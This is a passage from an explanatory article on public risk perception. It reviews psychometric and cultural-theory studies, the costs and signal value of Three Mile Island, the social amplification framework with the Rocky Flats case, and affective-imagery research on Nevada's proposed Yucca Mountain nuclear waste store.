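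*Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) tested cultural theory and the psychometric approach on 201 people in Norfolk, England, who answered questions about their worldviews and rated 13 risks. Each worldview was associated with a pattern of concerns that cultural theory would predict, but worldviews explained at most 14% of the variance in perceived risk, compared with up to 50% for the psychometric ratings. Sjöberg thought the evidence for cultural theory was flimsy, and that the general shape of someone's social life was too far removed from their opinion of a particular hazard. Freudenburg and Pastor objected that Douglas and Wildavsky had portrayed local protest groups as sectarian, when case studies more often described angry, rational people with fairly conservative private lives, many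 of whom worked closely with scientists.

The Norfolk comparison gave the psychometric questions a slight advantage, since they asked about the hazard whose risk they were supposed to predict, while the worldview questions asked about society in general. Marris and colleagues recommended using both, because worldviews may help explain why two people rate the same reactor so differently. Cultural theorists add that rating scales leave out much of what people argue about, including who gets the blame after an accident and whether anyone consented to the risk.

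### Do the two factors hold up?

Many researchers have replicated the dread and unfamiliarity factors. But in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argued that almost all of them had used the same method, so if that method is misleading, repeating it proves nothing. The most informative replications are therefore those that change something about the method.

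Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with few changes other than the participants, and the relative weight of the factors still shifted. In 1978, the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the nine scales and the second for 21%. In 2013, unknown risk accounted for 47% and dread for 37%. Spray cans and pesticides scored lower on unknown risk than before, while vaccinations scored higher on both factors. Participants also thought that scientists understood the risks of vaccination much better than the people exposed to them did.

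Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) ran a much larger test in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They compiled the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how safe or risky 100 items were on a scale from −100 to 100. In another, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine classic characteristics.

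Two dimensions again captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, but the first accounted for most of it. The first dimension covered dread and the likelihood of death, and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also didn't clearly measure the unknown, since newness and lack of knowledge were related to the first dimension at least as strongly. With a thousand hazards instead of 30, hazards appear to differ mainly along one dimension, from safe to dreadful, and in several smaller ways.

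Hussain and colleagues then compared the ratings with word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A computer learns most of these from the company that words keep in billions of words of text, but the researchers also made one from the words that people produce in association tests. They trained each model on some of the hazards and tested it on the rest:

| Model | Share of variance in average perceived risk predicted |
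|---|---|
| Nine psychometric ratings | 81.8% |
| Best single embedding (word associations) | 74.9% |
| Best pair of embeddings (text and word associations) | 79.4% |
| Nine ratings plus word associations | 91.0% |

The nine ratings predicted better than any single embedding, so the researchers of the 1970s had chosen their questions well. Combining the two approaches improved the predictions, which shows that the researchers' questions had left out some things, including emotional tone and how common or familiar the word for a hazard is. These results, too, are predictions of averages. Their accuracy is weak evidence about causes, because the pair of embeddings predicted nearly as well without anyone being asked about control, dread or death.

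*Public health crisis as a stress test* (*Journal of Risk Research*, 2026) examined American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences fell on one factor, and the two questions about knowledge fell on another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of the four. The study analysed each disease or vaccine separately, so its factors describe how people differ in their ratings of the same hazard, whereas the classic map describes how hazards differ. Still, lack of control and involuntariness have also moved between factors in earlier studies. In 1978, both grouped with newness and poor understanding. In 2013, lack of control grouped mainly with dread, and involuntariness was split evenly between the two factors.

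Dread has held up better than unfamiliarity, the other original factor. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that newness had no significant effect once they accounted for other characteristics, and Sjöberg also judged its effect to be weak. Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, found that newer activities seemed riskier when they held the other eight characteristics constant, while dread had no significant effect in the same analysis. With only 30 activities and closely related scales, such results can easily change from one analysis to the next.

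Opposition to nuclear technology has sometimes grown despite public information campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly fear what they do not know. Freudenburg and Pastor noted that the US Atomic Energy Commission's exhibits and demonstrations reached nearly five million people in 1967 alone, yet the American public later turned against nuclear power. They also cited studies from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea in which opposition grew alongside campaigns to reassure people about nuclear waste stores and similar facilities. This does not prove that information backfires, because officials may run more campaigns where opposition is already growing.

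### What the ratings can predict

The ratings are most useful for comparing hazards. If we know how a group rates a new technology on the nine characteristics, we can estimate fairly well how risky the group will think it is compared with other hazards. A regulator can reasonably use the ratings to predict which of 50 hazards will worry the public most.

Dread and unfamiliarity are much less useful for predicting what a particular person thinks, or what people want done. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* says they explain perhaps 15% of the variance among individuals in tolerance of a risk or demand for its reduction. One reason may be that psychometric surveys usually ask about danger to society as a whole. Sjöberg found that people tend to think most risks are greater for others than for themselves, especially when they feel in control, as smokers do.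 But for technological and environmental hazards, their demands for government action depend more on the danger they see to themselves than to others.

People may see something as risky without avoiding it, or even wanting it made much safer. Handguns topped the risk ranking in 2013, but participants on average wanted them only slightly safer. In 1978, the activities that seemed riskiest were generally the ones people most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. By 2013, those correlations had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

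Whether people avoid a technology also depends on whether they can do without it. In a 1999 Swedish survey, Sjöberg and his colleagues found widespread worry about computer viruses and credit card fraud, but also a very positive attitude towards computers. Sjöberg thought that information technology was unlikely to become stigmatised, partly because people saw it as irreplaceable. None of the nine classic scales measures whether a technology has an alternative.

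## Why can a small accident harm a whole industry?

Ratings of dread and unfamiliarity describe what people think of a hazard in general. Losses like those in Goiânia usually begin with a particular event, and a small event can lead to large losses. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, which did almost no direct harm to anyone's health but cost the nuclear industry many billions of dollars.

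### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump stopped in one of the station's two reactors. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency water supply. After nearly two hours, the top of the core began to boil dry. Fuel rods ruptured, and several million curies of radioactivity escaped, mostly as xenon and krypton, gases that the body does not retain.

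EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the American electricity utilities' research institute, reviewed the damage a year later. The most exposed member of the public was probably a man working on a nearby island, who received less than 40 millirem, while natural background radiation gives people about 100 millirem a year. On pessimistic assumptions, there was a 50% chance of one extra cancer among the 2.3 million people in the area over the next 20 years. A population of that size would have about 300,000 cancers anyway. Early telephone surveys found more anxiety, headaches and diarrhoea among people living within 15 miles.

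The financial damage was much larger. The President's Commission that investigated the accident put the direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, mostly for replacing the electricity the reactors would have produced. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that decontamination and repair alone would cost $500 million to $600 million, and that the owner had come close to a financial crisis. Other utilities also paid for the safety modifications that followed, which cost around $50 million per nuclear plant according to *Three Mile Island-2* (1982). Regulators stopped licensing new plants for a year, and by the spring of 1980 utilities had cancelled 16 nuclear projects.

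The best-known estimate of the total, $500 billion, comes from the same issue of EPRI Journal. The magazine estimated that the country had lost nuclear capacity equivalent to 2 million barrels of oil a day for the rest of the century, which would add "as much as $500 billion" to its fuel bill. Two million barrels a day for 20 years is about 15 billion barrels, so the estimate implies a price of about $34 a barrel. That was close to the price in 1980, but oil became much cheaper in the mid-1980s. The magazine also acknowledged that slower growth in electricity demand and difficulty raising capital had contributed to the cancellations. Utilities had been dropping reactor orders for several years before the accident. The $500 billion is best read as an upper limit, and it came from an institute whose members thought the new regulations excessive.

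Institutions did most of the avoiding, and little of this cost came from the public refusing nuclear electricity. A year after the accident, polls still found majorities in favour of nuclear power in Pennsylvania and nationally, and 58% of respondents in cities near the plant wanted the undamaged reactor restarted. A state commissioner in Wisconsin, however, encouraged a utility to abandon a project on which it had already spent $45 million, explaining, "We don't know yet what the aftermath of TMI is." Utilities gave similar reasons when they cancelled plants, fearing delays and expensive changes that regulators had not yet announced.

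### Accidents as warnings

Risk analysts in the 1970s and early 1980s often tried to calculate an accident's impact on society from the number of people it kills, N. In many of their models, this impact is proportional to N raised to a power, α. If α is 1, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 2, the large accident is 100 times as bad as the small ones combined. Many analysts chose a value above 1 because they believed people mind one large accident more than many small ones that kill as many people in total.

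Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths, N, can adequately model an accident's impact on society. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, for example, so raising N to any positive power would still give an impact of zero. They proposed that an accident's impact also depends on its signal potential, the degree to which people read it as a warning that similar or worse accidents will follow.

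They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten hypothetical accidents. Some, such as a bus skidding off an icy road, killed many people but revealed little. Others killed few people but suggested that a whole system was less safe than people had thought, such as a steering failure in a new model of car or a partial meltdown that released radiation only inside the plant. The women's ratings of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and how much effort society should make to prevent another, depended more on what the accident revealed.

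The researchers also asked people to rate 30 hazards by signal potential, meaning how far an accident would serve as a warning to society. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* placed these ratings on the map of dread and unknown risk, and they were highest towards the upper right, where hazards are both dreaded and unfamiliar. A train wreck can kill many people without much effect on the railways, because everyone already knows that trains sometimes crash. But a minor fault in a reactor can alarm a country if people take it to mean that the operators do not understand or control the reactor.

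Reacting strongly to a small accident is partly a sensible way to learn from evidence. Suppose we are 90% confident that a new type of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but allow a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. Twenty plants then run for five years, which makes 100 years of operation, and one has a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident was about 1% if the plants are safe and 63% if they are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are dangerous rises from 10% to 88%, regardless of how many people the accident killed. One more railway wreck hardly changes our estimate of the risk, because the accident rate for railways is already well known.

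People learn more from an accident when the technology is unfamiliar, and what they learn alarms them more when they dread the technology, since a higher chance of an accident matters more to them if they think it could empty a city. Three Mile Island did provide new information. Licensing had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, and the accident showed that small faults and mistakes could combine into something as serious. But many people also concluded that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe, whereas the official investigations found that the reactor building would probably have contained even a complete meltdown.

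The signal need not be an accident. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, whose work comes next, listed other events that could have the same effect:

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks |
| Waste migrates beyond the boundary of a hazardous site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute the validity of a health study | The experts do not understand the hazard |
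| Regulators say that a contaminant in drinking water poses a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people it will harm |

In the last case, a statement meant to reassure people works as a warning.

The evidence that people notice these signals is stronger than the evidence that the signals lead to costs. In slides for a later talk, Slovic wrote that a mishap's signal value determines its media coverage and long-range costs, giving as examples the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor disaster and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those events killed very different numbers of people, which fits his point. But researchers chose them after the costs were known, and the 1984 study measured opinions about imaginary accidents, not what any industry had paid.

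### How a response grows

Signal potential explains why an accident might alarm people who understand what happened, but most people hear about it second-hand. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out a framework for how the message changes on its way to them. The researchers worked at Clark University in Massachusetts and at Slovic's institute, Decision Research, and some of their funding came from the Nevada nuclear waste office that also paid for Petterson's work in Goiânia. They took the term "amplification" from communications theory, where each transmitter strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and passes on a new version.

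The process starts with an accident, a discovery of pollution or simply a report. Information about the event then passes through what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, journalists, activists, and the friends, neighbours and coworkers who repeat the news. Each station filters and interprets the information and attaches values to it.

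Four features of the information about an accident affect how much the public response grows. The first is volume, because repeated stories keep attention on the hazard and remind people of earlier failures, even if each story is balanced. The second is disagreement among experts, which makes the public less sure that anybody understands the danger. The third is dramatic detail, which people tend to remember. One example is the report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. The fourth is wording, because words have associations, so a "dump" sounds worse than a "disposal facility".

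People and institutions then decide what the event means. Individuals rely on mental shortcuts and their values. Political groups may take up the issue, which draws in new supporters and hardens opinions on both sides. People also judge whether the event is a warning of worse to come, and a place or technology may become stigmatized.

Those interpretations lead people to protest, move away, buy something else or pass a law. This behaviour has secondary impacts, which people also notice and respond to. A fall in house prices, for example, can become a news story and set off another round of interpretation and behaviour. Kasperson and colleagues compared this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin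 Mont d'Or cheese, French producers of the same cheese expected to profit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%.

The response to an accident can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation.

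### Large hazards that draw little response

The same stations can also weaken a response, which Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation. Their examples were smoking, driving without a seat belt, aflatoxins (potent natural carcinogens) in peanut butter, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses.

Radon is a good comparison with Three Mile Island. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at a nuclear power station under construction elsewhere in Pennsylvania, began setting off the plant's radiation alarms. The contamination came from his home, where investigators found a very high concentration of radon. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among smokers. Yet many homeowners have never tested for it, and no mass movement has formed against it.

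Radon has several features that should frighten people, according to the usual rating scales: it is invisible, its effects take years to appear, and it causes cancer. But it lacks most of what the framework requires for a response to grow. Radon deaths happen one at a time and look like other lung cancer deaths, so there is seldom an event to report. The gas is natural, so there is no company to blame and no licence to oppose. Homeowners are best placed to raise the alarm, but they have a reason not to, because they would have to pay for repairs themselves and a bad test result might make their house harder to sell. Seeing neighbours live in similar houses for decades also reassures them.

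Some attenuation is unavoidable, since nobody could worry about every risk they meet in a day, but it also means that people fail to take cheap precautions. Roger and Jeanne Kasperson later wrote about "hidden hazards" that societies overlook for different reasons. Some hazards develop slowly and are spread across the globe. Others fall mainly on poor or marginal people with little access to journalists and officials. Still others, such as handguns in America, are tied to values that people want to protect.

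A single chemical can go through both processes. In 1984, the Environmental Protection Agency was deciding what to do about ethylene dibromide, a pesticide used on soil and stored grain that was also present in leaded petrol. The public was intensely concerned about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, though it knew that petrol emissions were a significant source. The filtering therefore began in the official risk assessment, and journalists and politicians heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not about the risk from the air.

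### Testing the framework

Researchers at Clark and Decision Research assembled a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from the preceding ten years, to find out what determines an event's social and economic impacts. They compared these impacts with the event's physical consequences, its news coverage and the public's perception of the risk. A first report, *Social amplification of risk* (1989), concluded that social processes substantially shape the impacts, but do so systematically, depending on the characteristics of the hazard and the event. Ortwin Renn, William Burns and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1992.

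The volume of press coverage was roughly proportional to an event's physical consequences, which does not suggest that journalists invent scares at random. Perceived risk, and the likelihood that groups would mobilise, depended more on how many people had been exposed than on how many had died or been injured. This is consistent with the idea of signals, since an exposure shows that something got out even when no one is hurt. Events also seemed especially worrying when people blamed them on incompetent management.

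An important weakness of this study is that the researchers relied on a panel of specialists to estimate social and economic impacts, because no consistent records existed for so many different events. Specialists probably remember the consequences of heavily reported events better, which would make coverage look more influential than it was. The same research programme later included detailed case studies of a few events. In some of them, heavy and sustained coverage did not produce the secondary impacts the researchers had expected, apparently because local people trusted the managers or depended on the facility for jobs.

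Researchers could follow one case for longer at Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium triggers for nuclear bombs. A fire there released plutonium in 1957, and officials told the public little about it. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. The raid released no radioactivity, but it was a strong signal that the plant was badly managed.

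In *Risk, Media, and Stigma at Rocky Flats*, Flynn, Peters and colleagues (1998) analysed newspaper coverage from the six years beginning with the raid and surveyed Denver-area residents. They linked dramatic coverage to perceptions of risk, and those perceptions to a reluctance to live near the plant. They regarded this reluctance as a form of technological stigma and concluded that social amplification was a reasonable framework for understanding what had happened.

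That is a modest claim, and the study's design could not have supported a much stronger one. The study had no comparable city without the coverage, and it surveyed residents after years of bad news, so it cannot show what they would have thought otherwise. People in Denver also had good reasons for distrust that did not depend on newspaper coverage. The physical danger to residents seems to have been small, though. High Country News reported on a large, federally funded study by the state health department that reconstructed the plant's past releases and found that the risks to the public had been low.

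### From bad news to a lasting mark

Most alarming news fades, so amplification alone does not explain why some places and technologies remain stigmatised. Roger Kasperson, Nayna Jhaveri and Jeanne Kasperson extended the framework in 2001 to deal with this. The early stages are the same: an event occurs, information about it spreads, and people form perceptions and images of the hazard. (Psychologists study those images by asking for word associations.)

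In the next stage, marking, people select one attribute of a place, product or technology and use it to identify the whole thing as risky and undesirable. The mark can be a warning sign, but more often it is a name or a phrase, as the number 57 was in Goiânia. Outsiders can use it to decide what to avoid without knowing anything about the original event.

Marking then changes the identity of the thing marked. Outsiders come to think of a town as the place with the waste, and residents may start to see it that way too. People then keep avoiding the town even without fresh news, and the losses this causes help confirm its new identity. Rocky Flats fits this description. Workers finished cleaning up the site in 2005, and much of it is now a wildlife refuge, but when the refuge opened to visitors in 2018, several local school districts had barred class trips there.

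The model is more a description than a tested theory. It lists the stages a stigma would have to pass through, but it does not specify how much coverage, or what kind of event, is enough to turn a scare into a stigma. Three Mile Island and the Vacherin scare both went through the early stages, but only Three Mile Island became a lasting symbol.

### What critics object to

No outcome would count against the social amplification framework. If a small accident causes an outcry, society amplified the risk, and if a large hazard causes none, society attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues admitted in 1988 that they did not have a full theory, which would have to explain why some risks are amplified more than others. In a review fifteen years later, the Kaspersons, Nick Pidgeon and Slovic still called it a framework and accepted that it was too general to be refuted as a whole. They defended it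 on the grounds that it brings together separate lines of research and suggests narrower claims that can fail. One such claim, that heavy coverage is enough to cause secondary impacts, failed in some of the case studies.

An amplifier makes an existing signal louder, so the metaphor seems to imply that a risk has a true size, which experts know and the public distorts. The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised this problem in a 1988 commentary published alongside the original article. He added that the metaphor makes people sound like passive receivers. Another commentator, Arie Rip, worried that researchers would concentrate on risks they thought the public had exaggerated.

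Kasperson and colleagues had denied that amplification implies distortion. They wrote that "there is no such thing as" a true risk on one side and a distorted one on the other, and that amplification can correct technical assessments that leave out fairness, lost trust and other indirect harm. But they also introduced the subject as the puzzle of why "relatively minor" risks cause so much concern, and they judged which risks were minor by technical experts' estimates of deaths, injuries and damage. We can reasonably use these estimates as a baseline without assuming that any response above it is a mistake. After Three Mile Island, some of the extra spending went to better training and instruments and some went to requirements of doubtful value, and calling the response "amplified" does not distinguish between the two.

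A 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Slovic provided early evidence that the media influence how people perceive risk. Two American newspapers reported violent and accidental deaths far more often than deaths from disease, and people's estimates of how many die from each cause were biased in a similar way. This doesn't show that the newspapers caused the bias, because editors may print what readers already find interesting, and editors and readers may both be drawn to vivid deaths. Anders af Wåhlberg and Lennart Sjöberg reviewed the research in 2000 and judged that the media are only one influence among many. Coverage seemed to affect people's views of dangers to society more than their views of dangers to themselves.

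The cases above give the critics some support. Most Americans still favoured nuclear power after a year of coverage of Three Mile Island. The panic over Goiânia began with one television broadcast, not with the earlier newspaper reports, which suggests that the manner of the coverage can matter more than the amount. A defender of the framework can reply that news coverage can harm an industry without changing most people's minds. It may be enough that regulators, investors and wholesalers expect the public to react.

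Amplification can also happen without journalists. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten participants. The facts gradually dropped out or became less accurate, while each person's opinion of the danger influenced the next person's. Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills (2018) ran a similar experiment comparing a dreaded subject, nuclear power, with a less dreaded one, food additives. Every chain began with a balanced text, but the messages became more negative as people passed them on, especially those about nuclear power.

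These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the Rocky Flats case because the researchers controlled what the first person read. But they are artificial, since people outside a laboratory hear from many sources and can ask questions. Jagiello and Hills tried to correct the bias by showing some participants further down the chain the original balanced text again, but this did not reduce it.

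## How do images turn people away from a place or product?

The name of a place or product can put people off long after they have forgotten the news that first alarmed them. Psychologists explain this with affective imagery, the thoughts and pictures that a name brings to mind and the good or bad feelings attached to them. The best-known research on how such images relate to people's choices comes from Nevada. In December 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site the Department of Energy would study for permanent underground storage of the country's most radioactive waste. Nevada officials worried that tourists, retirees and businesses would start to avoid the state, and the state's nuclear waste office commissioned research on whether they would.

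### Why the researchers did not simply ask

People's answers about whether they would avoid a place may not predict what they would do. In a national survey, 41% of respondents said that a nuclear waste store 100 miles away would make a place less desirable for a convention, and 73% said it would make the place less desirable for raising a family. Slovic, Layman and colleagues, in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, did not trust these answers. Building and filling the store would take 40 to 60 years, and people may not know how it would affect a holiday they have not begun to plan. Earlier studies, including one on proposed offshore nuclear power stations, had also suggested that people's statements about how they would behave near nuclear facilities were unreliable. And people who object to nuclear waste may say they would stay away just to express their objection.

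The researchers therefore broke the question into three claims that did not require anyone to predict their own behaviour. The first was that people's images of a place influence whether they want to go there. The second was that a nuclear waste store evokes strongly negative images. The third was that these images would gradually become attached to Nevada and Las Vegas. If all three are true, the store should lead some visitors to avoid Nevada.

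In the spring and summer of 1988, the researchers ran three telephone surveys of about 400 people each. In the first, residents of Phoenix, Arizona, answered questions about San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver and Los Angeles. In the second, another Phoenix sample answered questions about four states, including Nevada. In the third, a national sample of business executives considered four cities as places to open or expand a business.

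Interviewers first explained word association with the example of baseball, which might make someone think of the World Series or hot dogs. They then named each of the four places in turn and asked for the first thought or image that came to mind, then the next, up to six. Respondents next rated each of their own images from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive), then ranked the places as somewhere to take a holiday, accept a job or retire. Interviewers did not mention nuclear waste until after the rankings, so their questions could not have prompted anyone to think of it before then.

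### Adding up the images

To predict a person's choices, the researchers simply added up the ratings for each place and assumed that the person would prefer the place with the highest total. They called this the summation model. Here are the answers of one person, respondent 132:

| San Diego | Denver | Las Vegas | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| very nice, +2 | high, +2 | rowdy town, −2 | smoggy, −2 |
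| good beaches, +2 | crowded, 0 | busy town, −1 | crowded, −2 |
| zoo, +2 | cool, +2 | casinos, −1 | dirty, −2 |
| busy freeway, +1 | pretty, +1 | bright lights, −1 | foggy, −1 |
| easy to find way, +1 | busy airport, −2 | too much gambling, −2 | sunny, 0 |
| pretty town, +2 | busy streets, −2 | out of the way, 0 | drug place, −2 |
| **Total: 10** | **Total: 1** | **Total: −7** | **Total: −9** |

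The model predicts that respondent 132 would most like to visit San Diego, followed by Denver, Las Vegas and Los Angeles, which matches the respondent's own ranking.

The model did much better than chance, though it was not always so accurate. Across the whole sample, it correctly predicted the favourite holiday city for 55% of respondents and the least favourite for 56%, compared with 25% by chance. It predicted the exact order of all four cities for 26.4%, compared with 4.2% by chance. The results were similar for jobs, retirement and the four states, and the model correctly predicted the first choice of 47% of the executives.

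The researchers also compared the cities in pairs. When one city's total was lower than the other's by an average of 6.2 points, respondents preferred it 27.4% of the time. When its total was higher by an average of 11.4 points, they preferred it 90.7% of the time. Between those two averages, each extra point went with a rise of about 3.7 percentage points in how often they preferred the city. A single bad association could therefore matter a good deal, since at that rate replacing one image rated +2 with one rated −2 would go with a drop of about 15 percentage points.

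Respondent 132 rated a busy freeway in San Diego +1 but busy streets in Denver −2, and did not mind crowds in Denver but hated them in Los Angeles. These ratings suggest that people may rate an image according to how much they already like the city. If so, the totals partly measure the preference they are supposed to predict.

To check this, the researchers asked 150 young adults in Eugene, Oregon, to give images of four cities and rank the cities, with some doing the ranking first. Another 28 people, who did not know the rankings, rated the more than 2,000 different images. The totals from these independent ratings predicted 66% of first choices, so the original result did not arise only because people rated their own images. Preferences could still shape which images come to mind, since someone who loves San Diego may think of its beaches before its traffic. To rule that out, researchers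 would have to give people a new image of a place and see whether their preferences changed.

### From preferences to trips

People may not visit the cities they say they prefer in a telephone survey, so the researchers also checked whether images predicted actual travel. In late 1989, 16 to 18 months after the first interviews, they tried to contact all 802 Phoenix respondents again and asked those they reached where they had been on holiday. The estimated probability that someone had visited a given state rose from about 7% for those with the lowest image totals in 1988 to 61% for those with the highest. The relationship was weaker for cities.

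The researchers could not reach about 60% of the original respondents, and only about 130 people from each survey took part again. People who had kept the same phone number may have had more settled habits than those who had moved. The prediction also used only the image totals. A person with family in California might have fond images of the state and visit it often, without the images causing the visits.

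When Slovic and colleagues averaged each person's totals from 1988 and 1989, the range widened to between 3% and 70%. They inferred that averaging had removed some random error, which is plausible because the two totals correlated at only 0.52 for cities and 0.42 for states. But people gave the 1989 images after their trips, and a good holiday could have made those images more positive. The figures based on 1988 alone are therefore better evidence that images predict behaviour.

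### Did nuclear images stick to Nevada?

The cities survey strongly supported the second claim, that a nuclear waste store evokes bad images. When the 402 respondents heard the phrase "underground nuclear waste storage facility", their most common response was some version of "dangerous", with 179 mentions. Death and sickness had 107, pollution 97 and war 62. Only 17 responses suggested that such a store was necessary, and two of those were "necessary evil". The interviewers did not ask people to rate these images, but few sound positive.

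The third claim was much weaker. No waste store existed, so nobody could observe its effect on Nevada's image, and fewer than a fifth of the people in the cities survey knew that Nevada was the leading candidate site. Of the more than 1,500 images they gave for Las Vegas, two were nuclear. In response to the phrase about nuclear waste, they named Nevada or Las Vegas 34 times and other places, such as Utah, 35 times.

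The researchers had to use the government's nuclear weapons test site, next to Yucca Mountain, as a substitute. In the states survey, 39 people gave at least one nuclear image of Nevada, such as "nuclear bomb" or "radiation", and 354 gave none. The average image total for Nevada was 0.18 among those who gave nuclear images and 2.56 among the others. Grouping people this way almost guarantees such a difference, because replacing one mildly positive image with one rated −2 would be about enough to produce it. Holiday preferences are more informative. Among people with nuclear images, 49% ranked Nevada last of the four states as a holiday destination, compared with 27% of the others.

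This is only a correlation, and it rests on 39 people who had nuclear images. The images were not assigned at random, so these people may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their politics. Nevada was also unpopular among people without nuclear images, 78% of whom ranked it third or last.

The test site can also be used as evidence against the third claim. The government had been testing bombs there since the 1950s, yet only 15% of the people who knew the site was in Nevada gave a nuclear image of the state. Slovic and colleagues replied that the tests were secret and underground, whereas trucks and trains would make tens of thousands of visible waste shipments across the country. They also suggested that an image might need to be repeated a certain amount before it becomes central to how people think of a place. Both points are reasonable, but neither could be tested without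 a working waste store. Whether Nevada or other places near nuclear sites lost money is a separate dispute.

### Who picks up the images

A bad image of a place does the most damage when it reaches people who would otherwise have gone there. The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith, whose research the Department of Energy funded, thought that the original studies had neglected this. In *Stigma models*, his report for Argonne National Laboratory, he proposed that people's ideology and culture affect both how readily they acquire a nuclear image of a place and how bad they think that image is. He tested this with a national survey and a longer survey in Phoenix.

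*Are Fear and Stigmatization Likely, and How Do They Matter* (O'Connor, 2001), a review written for a contractor working on the Yucca Mountain project, reports that people's ratings of their images strongly predicted where they wanted to go on holiday, as in the earlier studies. But some people rated nuclear images quite positively. Liberals and egalitarians tended to give them worse ratings, and conservatives and fatalists better ones.

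People who disliked nuclear images of Nevada also tended to dislike images of its gambling, prostitution and entertainment. This suggests that a nuclear waste store would mainly repel people who wouldn't have visited Las Vegas anyway. Jenkins-Smith contrasted this with a place that attracts visitors with its unspoiled nature. People who love such a place are likely to be those who most dislike nuclear waste, so the same facility could drive away the place's best customers.

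Bad images may still influence gamblers. Slovic and colleagues had looked separately at the 246 respondents who mentioned gambling when they thought of Las Vegas. Those who rated gambling +2 were influenced by their other images of the city as much as those who liked it less were. The two findings are compatible because keen gamblers seem less likely to find nuclear waste repellent, though one who did would probably be put off.

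The link between images and behaviour is also weaker than the Nevada results may suggest. O'Connor quoted the psychologist Stephen Kraus, who told a federal review board in 1995 that he had found 80 or 90 fairly sound studies of whether attitudes predict behaviour, and that the answer was "sometimes".

Doug Easterling, who had worked on several of Nevada's own studies, pointed out that people could avoid the state for two independent reasons. They might believe a visit would be dangerous, or they might accept that the place was safe but find the thought of it unpleasant. In the second case, evidence of safety would not bring them back.

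### One feeling, two judgements

In practice, disliking something and thinking it dangerous are hard to separate. According to the theory of the affect heuristic, people often judge a technology by their overall feeling about it instead of weighing the evidence. (A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and psychologists use "affect" for a feeling that something is good or bad.) They judge the benefits to be high and the risks low if they like the technology, and the reverse if they dislike it.

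The theory was meant to explain why, in many surveys, the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. This is puzzling because people usually ban or abandon things that are very dangerous and of little use, so risk and benefit should tend to rise together in the real world. Gregory and Mendelsohn proposed that people subtract some of the benefit when they judge risk, which would be a calculation more than a feeling.

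Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to tell these explanations apart by putting people under time pressure. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown. Time pressure should weaken the link between their risk and benefit ratings if people work out a net risk by careful thought, but strengthen it if they rely on a quick feeling.

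Time pressure strengthened the inverse link between risk and benefit ratings. The correlation across students, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. It was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, and for alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71. However, each group had fewer than 30 students, and those under time pressure were not much faster, averaging about 4.4 seconds per risk rating compared with 5.5 seconds for the others. When the researchers instead compared each student's ratings of different items, the effect of time pressure was only borderline statistically significant.

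The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. 219 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued either that the risks were high or low, or that the benefits were high or low. No text discussed both risks and benefits.

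The text on the low risks of nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no new information about benefits.

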